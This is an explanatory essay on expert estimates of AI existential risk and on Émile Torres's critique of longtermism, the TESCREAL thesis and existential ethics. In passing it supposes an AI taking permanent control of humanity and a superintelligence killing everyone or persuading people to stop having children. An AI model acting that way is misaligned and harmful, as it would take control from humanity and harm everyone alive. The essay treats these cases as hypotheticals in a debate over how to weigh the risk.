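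These figures are medians, except for the individual judgements. The tournament experts' figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, while their totals come from experts in several fields, so AI's share of each total is approximate.

### AI's growing share

Ord's total is close to that of the 2008 Oxford poll, but AI accounts for about 60 per cent of his total, compared with about a quarter of the poll's. The Oxford participants thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity, whereas Ord thought it a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. That term also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as an AI taking permanent control without killing everyone.

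Part of the shift comes from declining concern about nanotechnology. In 2008 nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Ord put nanotechnology in a group of "other anthropogenic risks", to which he gave a combined chance of one in 50.

The 2026 survey has the best measure of AI's share of the risk, because the institute calculated it for each person and then took the median. Among the experts, the median share was 67 per cent if AI progresses rapidly and about 30 per cent if it progresses slowly. Their estimate of the AI risk itself was 10 per cent in the rapid scenario and 2 per cent in the slow one. Both estimates are below the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 for a catastrophe of the same size. The panels differ, so this is weak evidence of a fall, but it does not support the idea that experts have become steadily more alarmed.

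The share of the danger attributed to AI also depends on how people classify causes. Experts who attributed most of it to AI argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other threats that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the remaining threats substantial in their own right. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, two people who agreed on how likely the resulting pandemic was might still classify it differently, one under AI and the other under biotechnology.

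### Who answers matters more than when

The tournament's AI specialists and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months, but the specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Differences between groups can be even larger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The Harvard audience's median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The paper attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend, though the question's wording and date also differed.

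The summit has the same weakness as the Oxford poll, because its organisers invited people who already worked on existential risk. Participants' answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Some distinguished sharply between the two outcomes in the question, and one put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

A researcher can also assign a real probability to extinction without it being their main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported on thousands of open-ended answers, in which the main concerns were more immediate and social. This is compatible with a median of 5 per cent, because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while a request for a probability makes everyone consider the same event.

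Past accuracy does not yet show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. More questions resolve in 2030, and according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these should help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long-run danger.

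## Why did Torres break with longtermism, and what do they now say about AI?

In 2021 Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in an Aeon essay, *Against longtermism* (also titled *Why longtermism is the world's most dangerous secular credo*). Torres mentioned that they had published a book defending longtermism four years earlier. They still cited Rees's even odds and thought the danger serious, but had changed their mind about why extinction would matter and who should shape the future.

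### A gradual break

In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres says they belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019. In *TESCREALism*, an interview with R. U. Sirius, they recall that they were at first "really critical" of transhumanism when they discovered it in the mid-2000s, and that they attacked it in their second published paper.

Torres began to doubt longtermism again while still part of the movement. In 2018 they questioned maxipok in *Futures*, arguing that settling space might lead to ruinous wars. They also wrote a paper for *Inquiry* on the many definitions of "existential risk". Bostrom's original definition covered anything that would stop humanity from creating a posthuman civilisation. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres objects that if people gave up dangerous technology and lived happily in small green communities for the rest of Earth's history, this would count as an existential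 catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, in the same category as a nuclear war that starved nine billion people.

Torres argued against longtermism at length in a 2021 mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* The title refers to Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021). He grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but thinks newer versions of longtermism avoid them. Ord, for instance, proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before changing itself or settling space. If people then chose to stay human and remain on Earth, longtermists need not call it a catastrophe. This addresses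 the case of the green communities but leaves open who would take part in the decision. Torres calls the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across, but that doesn't rebut the argument.

At this stage Torres wanted to reform longtermism. They ended the mini-book by hoping to "rehabilitate" it, and in *A Harmful Idea* they say they would call themselves a longtermist of a different sort. (Elsewhere in the same piece they say they are not one.)

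### Possible people and present suffering

Torres's basic objection concerns Bostrom's multiplication. They reconstruct the reasoning roughly like this:

1. A happy life that never begins is as great a loss as an equally happy life cut short.
2. The future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ happy people, most of them digital minds in computer simulations.
3. People should do whatever produces the most expected well-being.
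4. Therefore a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction does more good than relieving the suffering of everyone alive.

Torres thinks the conclusion is monstrous and blames it on the claim about lives that never begin. They ask readers to imagine Jack, who could have been born two decades ago but was not. Nobody mourns Jack, and Torres places the death of a best friend "in an entirely different universe" from his absence. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres writes that this "abstract numbers game" trivialises past atrocities and gives people an excuse to play down future ones.

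Belfield replies that the case for longtermism doesn't depend on digital minds or minuscule probabilities. If humanity lasts only as long as an average mammal species, trillions of people are still to come. He cites Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk and thinks good policies might reduce that risk by 1 to 10 per cent.

His reply makes the reasoning less strange, but reducing the risk of extinction still ranks far above relieving present suffering. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save an expected 500 billion lives, over sixty times the present population. To avoid this ranking, one must also reject the claim that it is a loss when people never come to exist.

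Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, defended that claim in an essay. *A Harmful Idea* is Torres's reply and reprints about half of her essay. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many would grieve because they wanted children, but she thinks there would be a further loss, because nobody would be left to laugh at a joke or listen to music. Torres says there would be no further loss. Neither has an argument that would persuade the other, and much of the dispute depends on which reaction a reader shares.

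Ozy Brennan raises a different difficulty in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk. Most victims of climate change have not been born yet, so anyone who wants to prevent it must care about future people. Torres does care about them, and accepts that we should not leave our nuclear waste as a problem for anyone alive 5,000 years from now. But Torres denies that anyone has a duty to make sure that as many people as possible exist.

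The same reasoning can also rank people alive now. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country might matter more, other things being equal, because of its effects on later generations. Torres argued that the passage could support white supremacy. Balwit answers that Beckstead valued the lives equally in themselves, that other things are not equal because donations go further in poor countries, and that he gave to charities there. Torres welcomes the donations but replies that a theory with such an implication is flawed even if nobody acts on it. Balwit's reply shows that Beckstead didn't think poor people's lives were worth less, but it doesn't remove the implication that saving a life in a rich country might matter more.

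### Could the reasoning license atrocities?

If preventing extinction is worth vastly more than anything else, and a good enough end justifies any means, then any act, however terrible, is justified if it makes extinction slightly less likely. Torres borrows an example from the statistician Olle Häggström in which this reasoning leads to the conclusion that Germany should be destroyed with nuclear weapons.

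In Torres's example, Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in Manhattan in 1,000 years, while Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If all these lives would be equally happy, total utilitarianism treats the two cases alike, so anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy too. Torres notes that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey under idealised conditions, but finds torturing Suzy unthinkable.

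Belfield says this is an old objection to every theory that judges acts only by their consequences, and that other moral theories face similar hard cases. He also rejects the mass surveillance that Bostrom had explored as a way to stop individuals from misusing technology. He thinks the main threats come from armies and large companies, so watching everybody would achieve little. If he is right, his argument also counts against Torres's earlier work, since *Agential Risks* treated lone attackers and small groups as central to the danger.

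Brennan adds that hardly anyone follows the reasoning to its conclusion. Philosophers usually treat the claim that a minuscule chance of saving humanity justifies murder as a paradox to solve. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning they stop following an argument when its implications are appalling. The extreme acts Torres fears have mostly not happened, and Brennan says the activities Torres complains of include raising funds, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists. But Brennan concedes that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop. So longtermists' restraint comes from their caution and ordinary decency, and Torres is right that it doesn't come from multiplying probabilities by stakes.

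How much this matters depends on whom longtermism influences. Balwit complains that Torres treats philosophy papers as practical advice. Torres answers that the field aims to change the world and has influenced some of the world's most powerful people. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to the Aeon essay, argues that a few million dollars from a couple of billionaires, along with essay contests and scholarships, do not prove that a movement has changed much.

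### Does longtermism need total utilitarianism?

Torres argues that the absence of possible people is an enormous loss only under total utilitarianism or something close to it. Most moral philosophers reject total utilitarianism, so they have no reason to accept longtermism. An opposing theory, contractualism, judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably object to the principle behind it. People who never exist cannot object, so Torres concludes that under this theory longtermism "doesn't get more than an inch off the ground".

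Belfield answers that Ord also appeals to conservatism, virtue, and obligations to the past generations whose work we inherited. Torres later conceded in a public discussion, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that a person can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian, though they said utilitarianism has been "hugely influential".

Belfield is therefore right on the narrow point. A debt to our ancestors is a reason to keep civilisation going, but it does not grow with the number of descendants. Longtermists who rely on it can still say that extinction would be a special kind of loss, but they can no longer say that a minuscule reduction in risk outweighs the suffering of billions.

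Balwit also pointed out that Torres quoted Bostrom unfairly. Torres quoted him as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority "one, two, three and four", but left out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres replies that the criticism is aimed at the view, not at Bostrom. That is a fair distinction, but readers needed the missing words to see that Bostrom was working out what one theory implies.

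### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres's next argument is historical. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms and founded the research institute DAIR, were writing about the people behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across most intellectual tasks. They kept listing the same movements after each name, so they shortened the list to TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass humans, cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe, and rationalists try to think and decide better.

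The resulting paper came out in First Monday in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it as an answer to the question of how AGI became a dominant goal. Its argument has four steps:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which replaces selective breeding with technology as the way to produce superior people.
2. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share its leading figures and its hope of a technological utopia.
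3. People from these movements started and funded the effort to build AGI.
4. Therefore the race to build AGI has roots in eugenics, and many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive in it.

The history of transhumanism is the best-supported part. The word dates from 1957, according to Globaia, a group that has published a digest of the paper. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised it, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Torres had already made the connection to eugenics in 2017, when discussing embryo selection, but did not object to a voluntary form of it. They now think even a voluntary programme would restrict people's freedom in practice.

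The movements are linked, but some more closely than others. Bostrom had ties to nearly all of them, and Ben Goertzel, a leading cosmist, co-edited an early book on AGI. But in the Truthdig discussion, Gebru herself says that the later letters of the acronym need not involve transhumanism, and she sees the wish to maximise something as what they have in common.

Brennan accepts part of the thesis. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will decide the future and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The acronym helps outsiders notice such assumptions. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one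 of the beliefs as holding them all, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Globaia's digest includes the same caveat, so Brennan's complaint applies more to Torres's popular articles than to the paper.

Other critics reject the term "TESCREAL" altogether. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* compares it to an ethnic stereotype. James Hughes, who directs the IEET, and the researcher Eli Sennesh titled their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They still objected to the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). "Conspiracy" seems too strong for an argument based on published statements and open affiliations.

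Brennan does not answer the claim about eugenics. The history alone cannot show that AGI is a bad goal, since a project can outgrow its origins. The thesis therefore depends on whether the old prejudices survive. Torres's evidence is mostly a list of offensive statements by prominent people. It counts against those people, but we can't infer from it how common such attitudes are among the thousands who build AI. Brennan notes that many of them have never heard of these movements. Profit and competition between companies could also explain much of the race to build AGI.

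The paper also argues that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because it has no defined use. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres contrast it with systems built for particular tasks, which engineers can check against a specification. This objection doesn't depend on the paper's historical argument. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites them, likewise asks researchers to set specific goals. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the history to argue that the proposed utopias leave out Black and other marginalised people.

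### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres also worked out a position to replace longtermism. In *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of thinking about the subject, and in later papers, they develop "existential ethics", the study of whether human extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. It depends on distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead.

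Nearly everybody agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On "equivalence views", nothing else about extinction is bad. On "further-loss views", including longtermism, being extinct is also bad because of everything that would never happen. On "pro-extinctionist views", being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most supporters of these views oppose killing anyone.

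The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference in badness between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. An equivalence theorist, by contrast, thinks the last 1 per cent of deaths are as bad as any other 1 per cent, and that the badness stops increasing once everyone is dead.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres applies the three views to AI. A superintelligence might kill everyone with drones or engineered viruses, or it might persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years.

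| View | It kills everyone | It persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and the lost future makes it far worse | Still a great tragedy |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens, but the world is better afterwards | Good |

In the persuasion case, Torres gives the machine a "superpower" of social manipulation but assumes that it wins people over with genuinely good arguments and without coercion. If it manipulated them, an equivalence theorist could object to the manipulation.

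Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". They add that going extinct might be worse than its death toll alone would make it, because people who knew everything was ending would lose the usual comforts. They also have some sympathy for the other two views, and think suffering counts for more than happiness.

The size of the risk matters more under this position. A total utilitarian could make preventing extinction the top priority even if its probability were one in 100,000, which would mean about 80,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Torres can rank it near the top only if the risk is fairly high.

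### Torres on AI now

Torres still thought the risk was high after the break. In *A Harmful Idea* they put the probability of human extinction within a century at "perhaps between 15 and 25 percent" and expected it to keep growing. This equals an annual risk of about 0.16 to 0.29 percent, well above Stern's assumption. Torres did not explain how they reached the range, so it is another subjective estimate, close to those in the 2017 book.

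Their view of AI has shifted more. In August 2022 they still warned in The Washington Post that AI could accidentally wipe out humanity. By the 2025 article they were "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" position. They dismissed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as mostly science fiction, arguing that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. That is a good reason to doubt any single scenario, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone, which could happen in many different ways.

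Torres's 2026 writing is gloomy, but it does not return to their 2017 position. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, from September, they write that the state of the world has worsened since about 2017 and that the decline seems to be accelerating. They treat beliefs about the probability of extinction as part of an "existential mood", which depends on whether the public thinks extinction is possible, likely or near. Four days earlier, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) had pointed out that nobody has a scientific way to calculate the odds, and that some people who quote a "p(doom)" mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation.

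In November, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres called the AI race "out-of-control" and announced that they were founding an institute to oppose the ideologies behind it. Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, who puts the probability of doom above 95 per cent, also wants AI research to stop, but he and Torres disagree about the future they hope to protect. Brennan asks how anyone would enforce a moratorium without threatening force, which Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for contemplating.

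Brennan objects even more strongly to Torres's earlier call to slow or halt technological innovation, pointing out that for most of history only half of children reached 15, and 96 per cent do now. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only dangerous technologies, in which case the proposal is sensible but close to one Bostrom had already made.

Torres's largest change of mind about AI concerns the control problem. In 2017 they hoped that humanity would eventually build a superintelligence that shared its values. Now they ask whose values those would be. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), they argue that many people in the movement want an "aligned" superintelligence so that they can merge with machines or upload their minds, and that most of them expect these posthumans to replace our species. Solving the control problem might then cause the end of *Homo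 sapiens* instead of preventing it. The word "extinction" can obscure this, because Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", a definition that a machine could meet after all humans had died.

Torres applies this description to nearly the whole movement, so Brennan's warning against treating it as one block applies again. In the same essay Torres quotes their own remark that TESCREAL is "just a name" for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview. If so, showing that Silicon Valley's leaders hold it adds little. Torres's complaint is also in tension with existential ethics. If everybody freely chose to become posthuman and nobody suffered or died early, an equivalence theorist would not object to the species disappearing. The complaint is strongest where a few companies make that choice for everyone else.
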